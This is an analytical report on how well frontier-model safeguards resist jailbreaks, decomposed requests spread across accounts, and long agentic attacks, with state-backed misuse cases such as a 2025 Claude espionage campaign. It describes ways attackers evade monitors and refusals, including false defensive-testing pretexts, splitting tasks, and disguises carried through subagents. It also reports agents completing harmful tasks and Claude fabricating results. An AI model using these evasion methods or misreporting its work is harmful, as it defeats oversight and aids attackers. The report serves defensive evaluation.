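Decomposition had by far its largest advantage against GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. It did worse than an ordinary jailbreak against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was easier to jailbreak. Attackers may therefore have more reason to split their tasks as developers get better at stopping jailbreaks. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses, and answering a question is much easier than carrying out a long task.

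GPT-5 also answered only about 48% of the supposedly harmless pieces. Refusals had no consequences in the experiment, but in practice they could lead to a ban. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 12 pieces, each piece has a 48% chance of being answered on each try, and each refusal carries a 10% chance of a ban. By the formula above, the attacker has only about a 30% chance of getting all 12 answers before a ban, so decomposition works best when the pieces look ordinary and are rarely refused.

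In real cases, the requests people make for harmful purposes often look ordinary. Brown and colleagues cite people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. The models helped with cover letters and interview questions, as they do for many honest applicants. The researchers also cite the January 2025 bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel. The bomber had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. An internet search could probably have answered much of this, so the case is better evidence that such questions can look ordinary than that ChatGPT made the bomber more capable.

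### Looking across conversations

When a harmful request is decomposed into harmless pieces, a filter that sees one piece at a time has little evidence of harm. Brown and colleagues measured how well a small open-weight classifier distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Their score, AUC, is the probability that the classifier rates a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on decomposed requests. Training it on examples of the attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

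They then had the system keep each user's most suspicious past requests so the classifier could judge them together. This raised the score for decomposition from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small classifier, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one. Apparently the classifier had to be fairly capable to use the extra context. Attackers could still hide by making most of their requests harmless, which drove up false alarms.

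The attacker can also spread the pieces over many accounts. In a 2025 espionage campaign (covered in a later section), Anthropic identified the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind to test defences. A weaker model planned the work and gave narrow tasks to copies of GPT-5.2 that weren't told the overall aim. On a set of difficult hacking exercises, the weaker model solved none alone and 37–40% with this help. An ordinary monitor caught the attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

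Their defence first uses the same kind of monitor to score how suspicious each request is. The system then groups requests with similar meanings, even if they came from different accounts. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, the system runs a language model on them together to check whether they belong to one attack. Because few requests reach this stage, the system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

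In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks, while the ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same rate of false alarms. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. When the ratio was ten to one, the new monitor caught 81–87% and the ordinary monitor caught 75%.

These gains are useful but modest, and the false alarms are a serious problem. At the harder test's false-alarm rate of 1.47%, a service would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged only 0.05% of requests in real traffic, though requests and conversations aren't directly comparable. Harmful conversations are also probably much rarer in practice than one in 100, and the new monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

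Comparing requests across accounts raises a further problem, because similar requests from ten accounts may come from one attacker or from ten students with the same assignment. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) studies this by keeping the visible requests the same and changing only whether the people behind them share the answers they receive. A monitor that reads only the requests can't distinguish these cases, so it needs evidence of who the users are, such as verified identities. Even then, each company normally sees only its own traffic, so an attacker can keep any one company from seeing the whole task by splitting it among several companies' models.

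Developers have started to address the part of the problem they can see. OpenAI says it improved how Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations. Its threat model for Astra includes a user combining permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

### Does a longer task help the defender?

A longer task gives a monitor more chances to detect harmful requests. OpenAI's cyber monitor for GPT-5.6 missed about one in five harmful cases on the company's hard test. If a task contained ten such requests and the misses were independent, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in 13 million.

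The misses are unlikely to be independent, however, because the same cover story can apply to the whole task. If the monitor classifies step five as part of a user's test of their own company's network, it will probably classify step 50 the same way, since each further step looks like part of the same legitimate project.

Brown and colleagues found some evidence of this when six people attacked successive versions of their monitor for two months. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as a single conversation grew to a few thousand tokens, but length beyond about 8,000 tokens didn't raise the rate further. An agent's task can run much longer than that, so most of a long run might add little to the monitor's chance of catching it.

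The monitor did flag more requests as evidence of related activity in other sessions accumulated. It also became better at catching ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers hadn't designed it for, because attackers reused variations of the same technique on different accounts. A universal jailbreak therefore saves the attacker effort, but using the same technique repeatedly leaves a recognisable trace.

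Long tasks can also reveal an attacker's purpose before the worst step. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), an agent carrying out a decomposed attack typically commits lesser harms, such as getting hold of credentials, several requests before the final one. A monitor that catches those can stop the attack without recognising the final request as harmful. In the simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the cross-account monitor cut the number of harmful steps before detection in the slowest cases from about 37 to 25. That might be soon enough to stop a 100-step task, but a 20-step task would already be finished.

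A long task therefore helps the defender most when its steps look suspicious in different ways and somebody can connect them. If only a few steps are harmful and the rest look like ordinary work, the length helps the attacker.

### When one answer might be enough

OpenAI makes a similar argument about different attackers, people seeking biological or chemical weapons. It expects them to keep probing for dual-use information. It is less worried about a single response that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesises that these attackers would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across several steps, which frequent refusals and bans would hinder.

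In cybersecurity, the agent does most of the repeated steps itself. It runs a command, reads the error message and tries again within seconds. In biology, the attacker has to do laboratory work and return with new questions when an experiment fails, perhaps over weeks. This gives the developer more time to review the account between questions, but there may be far fewer questions to catch.

Safeguards have to be stricter to have the same effect on a task with fewer steps. At the earlier figures of p = 0.9 and b = 10%, an attacker who needed only ten answers would have a 90% chance of getting them all before a ban, compared with 33% for 100 steps. But biology safeguards are stricter, and OpenAI's monitor missed only 5.2% of harmful biology cases in its hard test. If each of the ten questions had that chance of getting through, the attacker's chance of getting all ten answers before a ban would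 fall to about 0.003%. The real chance would probably be higher, because an attacker could reuse a wording that worked.

Beginners are more likely than experts to need repeated troubleshooting. A beginner trying to follow a known method may need help at every stage. An expert can solve most practical problems without a model and may be missing only one idea or design. A single answer could therefore help an expert a lot, and banning them after they received it would be too late.

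OpenAI draws a related distinction between two levels of biological risk: "High", where a novice pursues a known pathogen, and "Critical", where an expert pursues a new one. It relies on repeated obstacles to misuse for its current general-access models, and is preparing further safeguards for models that might reach the Critical level. It invited 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders to a two-day workshop to work out what holds back experts pursuing new pathogens. The resulting list includes laboratory work but also creative ideas and new designs, which a model might supply in far fewer exchanges.

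A single answer can matter in cybersecurity too. Before Log4Shell became public, a short description of the flaw would have been very valuable to a skilled attacker, who could have done the rest without the model. An agent might have needed hundreds of steps to find the flaw but only one message to pass it on. Programmers can release a patch once they learn of a software flaw, but a developer who discovers that a model has revealed a method for making a dangerous pathogen has no equivalent fix. This is a good reason to block single answers more strictly in biology, even if most attackers would need many.

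## How well do jailbreaks hold up over long agentic tasks?

The best jailbreaks leave a frontier model almost as capable as before, even over hundreds of steps. Safeguards can still stop the model before it finishes the task, depending on the jailbreak.

To test a one-off jailbreak, researchers ask the model a forbidden question, and a person or another model judges whether the reply is harmful. This can overrate the jailbreak, because a reply may appear to comply but give instructions that don't work. To test an agentic jailbreak, researchers give the model a whole task, leave the safeguards running and check the result. The attack succeeds only if the agent finishes the task, so it fails even if the safeguards allow 199 tool calls and stop the run at the 200th.

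Hacking benchmarks suit this kind of test because success is easy to check. In CyberGym, the agent either reproduces a known software flaw or doesn't. ExploitBench, which OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra, also gives partial credit, so it shows how far an agent got before something stopped it. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses.

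### The CyberGym experiment

OpenAI used CyberGym to test the best universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that its 700,000-hour automated search found. An attack could involve hundreds of tool calls and had to get past every safeguard.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking turned off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with safeguards on, before fixes | 10.0% |
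| Jailbreak, with safeguards on, after fixes | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak reduced the model's ability by 0.6 percentage points. An attacker who got past the safeguards could have used nearly all of the model's ability.

The third row shows the effect of blocking. The jailbroken model could solve 83.0% of the tasks without the safeguards but solved only 10.0% with them, so the safeguards prevented about 88% of its potential successes.

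Safeguards can have this effect even if they block very few calls. Suppose every task takes 200 calls and any block ends the run. The safeguards would have to let through about 98.9% of calls for 12% of runs (10.0/83.0) to finish, and at that rate only about 1.5% of 400-call runs would finish. But the jailbreak may have worked throughout 12% of the tasks and failed early on the rest, in which case doubling the length might make little difference. The 10.0% figure fits both explanations, so it doesn't show that longer tasks are safer.

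### UK AISI's contrary result

Some of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks of the same model, described earlier, kept working through long tasks and appeared to preserve its abilities on public hacking benchmarks. UK AISI and OpenAI therefore agree on whether jailbreaking reduces the model's abilities, but disagree on whether the safeguards stopped the attack.

Both results can be true because they concern different attacks. OpenAI's 0% is for a single jailbreak found by an automated search, while UK AISI's jailbreaks came from human experts with inside information. UK AISI's team looks for durable attacks from the start, since Davies defines a universal jailbreak as one that enables harmful processes requiring many interactions with the model. OpenAI also changed the safeguards between rounds, so a jailbreak that worked in one round may have failed in the next.

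The UK AISI result is harder to assess because OpenAI's system card doesn't give a success rate to compare with the 10.0%. UK AISI's blog lists no post about these jailbreaks. Still, OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product.

UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for an earlier version of GPT-5.5, and it also worked on agents. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking how well the final version held up, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

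Jailbreaks were less successful in OpenAI's tests of Astra. OpenAI reran the cyber jailbreaks reported for earlier models, and none produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. Systematic variations on established attacks also failed. A search for new techniques did find jailbreaks that elicited help with exploit development, and OpenAI added further protections against them. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model worse at the task, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

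These results support OpenAI's statement that Astra resists jailbreaks better over long sequences of steps. But OpenAI lists no jailbreak test of Astra by UK AISI, whose experts produced the strongest evidence against GPT-5.6.

### The jailbreak tax

Researchers express the jailbreak tax as a share of the model's normal performance:

tax = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

A model that normally answers 80% of questions correctly, but only 60% when jailbroken, has lost a quarter of its accuracy, so the jailbreak tax is 25%. Researchers usually measure this with harmless questions, on the assumption that a jailbreak would reduce accuracy on harmful ones by about as much.

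Early studies found that the tax could be very large. In 2024, Souly and colleagues reported that many published jailbreaks produced replies that looked compliant but were worse than the model's normal answers. Nikolić and colleagues named the tax in 2025, after testing eight attacks on versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models lost anywhere from almost none to more than 90% of their performance on mathematics and biology questions, depending on the attack. If every jailbreak caused losses near the top of that range, a developer could worry less about the ones that got through.

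More capable models pay much less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The researchers work at Anthropic, and most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of putting the question and kept the best result, as a careful attacker would. The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak and the average with one, for the least capable model and for the most capable one at its highest thinking setting:

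| Questions | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| Biology knowledge (WMDP Bio) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| Virology (VCT) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| Cloning of DNA (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

The average tax was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6. Nearly two thirds of the Opus figure comes from the cloning questions, and its average on the other four sets was about 3.5%.

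Many of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request, so the model has to work out what the user is asking before it can answer. Haiku 4.5 often failed to do this, while Opus 4.5 could read several disguises that Haiku couldn't. Across the answers the researchers checked, reading the disguise correctly was closely correlated with answering the question correctly. The tax was also higher on questions that needed more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall. Zhu and colleagues treat the link with reasoning as suggestive because they had only five sets of questions.

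A jailbreak that lowers a model's performance is still useful to an attacker if the model does better than whatever weaker model is easier to use. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. A loss of this size would give an attacker little reason to settle for a weaker model.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, however, so their average tax isn't necessarily the tax on a successful attack. Among those that often did get past, some elaborate disguises reduced the model's performance by about a third. The strongest, an automated attack developed at UK AISI, got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifiers on the three protected models and reduced performance by less than 5%. Better classifiers may therefore force less skilled attackers to use jailbreaks that damage the model's answers, but the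 most skilled can get past the classifiers with little of this damage. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the tax when they argue that a frontier model is safe to release.

### The tax on longer tasks

The 7.7% figure comes from single questions. Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with an agent, which had to complete open-ended biology tasks by searching the web and handing parts of the work to subagents. The model, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Under nine different jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40% of that score, which brings it down to about 35%. The same model lost only 8–15% on single questions.

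Small errors building up over many steps could explain much of the difference. If every step had to succeed, a jailbreak that made each step 1% less likely to succeed would cut the success rate on a 50-step task by about 40%.

When the researchers disguised only the opening request, the agent worked out what it meant and then carried on in plain language, which any monitor could read. Real attackers would face the same problem. To avoid it, the researchers told the agent to keep up the disguise throughout and to have its subagents do the same, but it only partly complied. Depending on the disguise, between 27.5% and 76.5% of its turns stayed hidden, and a real monitor would probably have caught the rest. The 40% loss therefore understates the effect of staying fully hidden, though a more skilled attacker might find a way to lose less.

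Differences in method and task may explain why Zhu and colleagues found a 40% loss while the loss on CyberGym was under 1%. Zhu and colleagues averaged over nine jailbreaks, most of which people had designed for single questions, while OpenAI reported the best result of an enormous search. Losses from the nine ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. The tasks also differed, and a technique that interferes with biology research may not interfere with reproducing a software flaw.

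The average matters less to an attacker than whether at least one jailbreak both preserves the model's ability and gets past the safeguards for the whole task. The mildest of the nine preserved the model's ability, but the researchers had no safeguards running, so they didn't test whether it could get past them. OpenAI's best jailbreak easily preserved the model's ability, but on most tasks it didn't get past the safeguards for the whole task. Some of UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 appear to have done both.

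### Agents that comply without a jailbreak

Some agents have carried out harmful tasks without a jailbreak. *AgentHarm* (2024) tested agents on 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. To score well, an attacked agent had to complete the task competently, not just agree to help. Leading models of the time often complied without a jailbreak, and simple universal jailbreaks made them comply more often while leaving their abilities intact. GPT-4o completed 48–55% of the harmful tasks without a jailbreak and 73% with one, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

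SafeArena, a 2025 benchmark, tested agents that use a web browser. In *Jailbreaking Aligned LLMs, Reasoning Models & Agents*, Reddy (2025) described one of its tasks, finding a forum about COVID-19 and posting a false claim that vaccines raise the risk of cancer. A model that would refuse this in conversation did it when given a browser. GPT-4o completed about 35% of the harmless tasks and not many fewer of the harmful ones, so it failed mainly because it lacked the skill.

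One likely explanation is that developers had mostly used example conversations to train models to refuse. A model can learn to refuse to write a false article without learning to stop before posting one. These results are old, and developers have since changed their training. After launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI added training on simulated agent tasks, based on real cyber-related use, so that its models would learn to act safely as well as reply safely. It reports that Astra recognises harmful agentic requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

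Newer tests still find large gaps in other products' safeguards. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone. At the first step, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of tasks involving harassment and abuse but only 1.4% of those involving online fraud. Seed-2.0-Pro refused 11.5% and 2.8%, respectively. The steps of a scam can be harder to recognize as malicious than a threatening message because they can look like ordinary messages and purchases.

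The same study found that agents refused considerably more often once they were carrying out the task, although the open models almost never refused, even then. An agent may agree to the opening request, then stop when it sees what it would have to do on the next screen. Testing only the first response therefore makes some agents seem more compliant than they are. How much a late refusal helps depends on what the agent has already done.

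An agent can also look safe because it refuses too much or fails at everything. *AgentBoundary* (2026) addresses this with groups of four closely matched tasks. Each group keeps the same tools and workflow but varies the facts that determine whether an action is permitted. For example, two tasks might give the agent the same instruction to share a customer's file, but only one has the customer's consent on record. A safe and useful agent would share the file only in that task. If the agent can complete the permitted task, its refusal of the forbidden one can't be due to incompetence.

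### One message or a conversation

Chat tests can also mislead when they stop after a single message. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared 15 closed models under single prompts and under conversations in which the attacker adapts to the replies. Both researchers work at Cisco, which sells AI security products, so the company has an interest in finding weaknesses. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in all. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on three of the models. Its last column gives the success rate that five independent single prompts would produce, as a rough guide to how much extra attempts alone could explain:

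| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack | Five independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 63.2% |

Five tries would account for nearly all of the increase for Claude Opus 4.5 but less than half for GPT-5.4, which suggests that adapting to GPT-5.4's replies helped a good deal. The comparison is approximate because attempts on the same model are rarely independent and real conversations vary in length.

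Three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-prompt attacks, one of them by almost 35 percentage points. The length of the conversations can't explain this, since an attacker with several turns could always open with the single prompt. The two sets of attacks probably tested different weaknesses. Model settings also mattered, as turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about 45 points.

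Conley and Chang tested the models without tools and without the content filters that companies add to finished products. The study is good evidence that a single-prompt score is a poor guide to how a model holds up in conversation. It is much weaker evidence about agents, because persuading a model to comply over several messages is different from keeping it working through hundreds of tool calls.

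### Tasks that last for days

None of these studies tested whether a jailbreak could last for days against live safeguards, although models can already work for that long. In OpenAI's capability tests, GPT-5.6 Sol researched vulnerabilities for several days at a time. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a test in which Astra, with up to 64 subagents, took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release, which had protections that the test version lacked. Human experts supervised the work but were not allowed to suggest ideas. OpenAI was measuring ability, so the agents didn't have to hide what they were doing.

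Results from shorter tasks may not extend to such long ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) found that even without a jailbreak, an agent's success rate can collapse beyond a certain task length. Agents can usually recover from mistakes on shorter tasks, but past this length one mistake tends to ruin the whole run. The length depends on the model and the type of work. A jailbreak that barely reduces performance over 200 calls might reduce it much more near the limit, though the limit would be higher for a better model.

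Teams of agents add another uncertainty. The lead agent can pass the jailbreak on to its subagents, as in the biology experiment, but each of them may refuse, drop the disguise or attract a monitor's attention. It can instead use decomposition, as in the attack that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built, though their exercises were much shorter than a campaign lasting days.

A longer test would also have to include slower safeguards, such as account reviews. OpenAI's outside testers attacked GPT-5.6 through a special testing connection, which is a good way to find jailbreaks but doesn't show how long an ordinary customer's account would stay open. An automated review might close the account after an hour, or a human reviewer might close it on the second day, before the task was finished. To find out, testers would have to run the whole task from ordinary accounts, without the reviewers knowing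 which accounts were theirs.

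## Have state-backed attackers got past the safeguards of frontier models?

Anthropic says state-backed attackers have got past its models' safeguards. In September 2025 it caught a group that it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. By August 2026 it had found more state-linked misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It has reported no such attack with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, but effective safeguards are only one of several possible explanations.

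### Why a state might be expected to succeed

The argument that states will succeed has five premises: every model has weaknesses; a state can pay for experts, computing power and many accounts; it can wait; it can keep any weakness it finds secret; and it needs to succeed only once.

By the end of 2025, UK AISI had jailbroken every model it had tried. This is good evidence that weaknesses remain, but it doesn't show that every model has a weakness that would last through a whole operation.

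Cost would not stop a state-backed attacker either. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 for under $14,000, but an intelligence service could easily spend more than that. It could also afford a search as large as OpenAI's, which would cost about $1 million in rented chips.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba who used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned them, the operators quickly moved to a second pool. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, an attacker who lost an account at every block needed about 11 replacements, so 5,000 accounts would be enough for about 450 such tasks. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that underground prices for stolen AI access more than doubled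 in 2026, but a state can afford the increase.

Jailbreaks of closed models are harder to keep secret than malware. Malware runs on the victim's computer, where the victim may never find it. A state can avoid publishing a jailbreak, but to use it, the state has to send it to the developer's servers, where the developer's monitoring may detect it.

Whether one successful jailbreak is enough depends on the task. An expert in biology might need only a single idea, but a spy who wants the contents of a ministry's mailboxes needs the model to keep working until it has them. The premises make it very likely that a state can get some forbidden help from any model. They give less reason to think it can run a long operation before the developer notices, which is what the group in the 2025 case was trying to do.

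### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic, which calls the attackers GTG-1002, confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The attackers chose the targets and built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The framework gave parts of each attack to several copies of Claude, which looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. For other software, the attackers mostly used ordinary open-source security-testing tools. Claude also kept notes, so the attackers could resume an operation days later or hand it to colleagues. There is some evidence that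 they passed their access to other teams after the first intrusions.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, a speed Anthropic said was impossible for human hackers to match (Fortune, 2025). People approved the move from scouting targets to attacking them, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take.

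Measured by time, people did only about 3–5% of the work in two examples from Anthropic's report, but they made the decisions that the rest of the attack depended on. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours on a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

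The attackers got Claude's help by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms and telling Claude it was taking part in defensive testing. They also split the work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic calls this jailbreaking in its summary of the case. It was an agentic jailbreak, but it took less effort than those UK AISI's experts develop, because it relied on a lie that a model can't easily check.

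Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check everything. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though they may be a smaller one for later models. Outsiders can't tell how much the jailbreak itself reduced Claude's performance and how much of the problem was the ordinary unreliability of a 2025 model.

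Anthropic eventually detected the operation in mid-September 2025 because it had gone on for so long. It investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities. Claude's refusal training had failed to stop the attackers, and monitoring caught them only after they had broken into several organisations. Banning an account doesn't recover stolen data or close access that the attackers have already handed to someone else.

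### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and reports Kevin Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are digital traces, such as network addresses, that let other defenders look for the same attackers. Without them, outsiders couldn't check the attribution to China or look for victims.

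Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted the jailbreak. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he refuses to believe that attackers can get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, suspected a political motive. The Stack quotes him telling a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating the senator. He meant that Anthropic would gain from rules that hold back its competitors, which included Meta.

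The complaint about missing evidence is fair. Anthropic was the only source, and its report partly promotes its model by describing it doing the work of a team of hackers. But the report also made the company look bad, because its safeguards had failed and its model had made up results.

Tentler's objection is weaker. Many people have had a model refuse a harmless security question, but someone else could still find a pretext that works. UK AISI's experts have since made GPT-5.6 Sol keep working through long hacking tasks, and earlier agents often did harmful tasks without any jailbreak. It is unclear how much Claude contributed. A skilled team with common tools could have broken into a handful of 30 organisations without it, and Anthropic didn't publish a comparison showing how much longer that would have taken.

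Anthropic's next large report addressed some of the criticism. It included indicators of compromise, and security experts mostly applauded it, according to Martin (2026) in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. The report still gave no figures for how much misuse the company detects overall.

### State-linked cases in 2026

The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The most serious hacking case involves a group whose activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

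This group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. AI agents did much of the work, from setting up fake websites to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected the group's malware, the agents rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The human operators mostly adjusted the workflows.

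Anthropic describes what the Russian group did with Claude but not how it got past the model's refusals. The group may have used a pretext, as GTG-1002 did, or asked for work that looked like ordinary programming. In the second case, the safeguards would have failed without a jailbreak in the usual sense.

Another operation, run by Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations and used Claude around the clock to look for unknown flaws in security products. One workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates. The group collected material that matched the Chinese state's intelligence priorities, but it concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, so it isn't clear that it worked for the government.

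Other cases show more of what the safeguards did:

| User | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese police academy student | A report naming ten citizens for police "control" | Claude refused, then helped after further prompting |
| Two units linked to Iranian security agencies | Software for surveillance | Claude refused explicit profiling and propaganda, but not many of the software requests |
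| Engineers in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | The safeguards blocked many requests but not all |
| A platform serving virologists, some at military institutes | A grant application to enhance the chikungunya virus | A classifier blocked the requests; the platform's developer had it send refused requests to a competitor's model |
| A researcher working on bird flu | Planning experiments to adapt the virus to mammals | Classifiers blocked the work on stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |

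The links to a state vary. Anthropic doesn't link the Yemeni engineers to a government, for example, and it doesn't claim that the virologists intended harm.

Most of these users also evaded Anthropic's access rules, for example by hiding which country they were in. That is a failure of safeguards but not a jailbreak. A Russian procurement manager who wants Claude to draft a polite email to a supplier only has to fake a location, because Claude wouldn't refuse the request itself. The clearest example of a jailbreaker in the table is the student in the first row, who apparently got past a refusal just by asking again.

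Splitting up the work was also common. One Iranian operator, whom Anthropic doesn't tie to the government, made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine of them. The safeguards were less effective when the operator broke the work into small web-development tasks over several sessions. The Yemeni engineers also split up their work on rocket software. After test-firing a rocket in a test that seems to have failed, they returned to Claude within hours to work out why.

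Bans had mixed results. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virology platform in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. A consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. Closing the consultant's account stopped further development, but the system still runs on the customer's computers with a different model.

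### What Google and OpenAI report

Google has described a similar trend. In February, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to work faster on reconnaissance, deception and malware. By May, GTIG said attackers were using AI on an industrial scale. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* reported that groups associated with China and North Korea were particularly interested in finding and exploiting software flaws. GTIG's November edition describes attackers who have moved beyond simple prompts to teams of agents that work on their own.

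These reports draw on attacks that involve Google's Gemini and other companies' tools, so they are evidence that the trend isn't limited to Claude. But a state group's use of a model doesn't show that the group got past the safeguards, since much of the work, such as translation or research on a target, is allowed for any user.

OpenAI also publishes threat reports, but Martin notes that Anthropic's report has in-depth analysis of several campaigns and technical indicators that OpenAI's lack. It would be a mistake to rank the companies' safeguards by the number of attacks they disclose, because a company that searches harder for attacks and publishes more will appear to have a bigger problem.

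Long autonomous campaigns are probably still a small share of misuse. Of 832 accounts in Anthropic's data, as summarised by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% used AI to write malware, while 6.5% (about 54 accounts) used it to help them move through a network they had already entered. The data end before the newest models, and 54 accounts could still do a lot of damage.

### Why are the strongest models missing?

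None of the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos-class models, except for one case of illicit distillation, which means secretly collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model.

The exception appears to be Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking exercises. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu gave up. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This case and that of the bird flu researcher who had to settle for Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 are the best evidence that strong safeguards change what determined users do.

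However, Zhipu was unusually easy to discourage because it wanted many good answers, so a classifier that blocked or degraded a large share of them made the project pointless. A spy agency that needs only one operation to succeed can tolerate many more refusals.

People also had little time to misuse Fable. It came out in June 2026, so it was available for at most three of the nine months the report covers, and the US government restricted it for part of that time. Only approved partners could use Mythos. Even without safeguards, these models would have produced fewer cases than Opus.

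Many attackers didn't need the strongest models. Anthropic found that the hacking operations relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices, and that none depended on a wholly new technique. An attacker who can hack a ministry with Opus has little reason to try to get past Fable's classifiers, and some can use open-weight models instead. As models improve, though, they may find ways into targets that resist the familiar methods, and attackers will then have more reason to try to get past the strongest model's safeguards.

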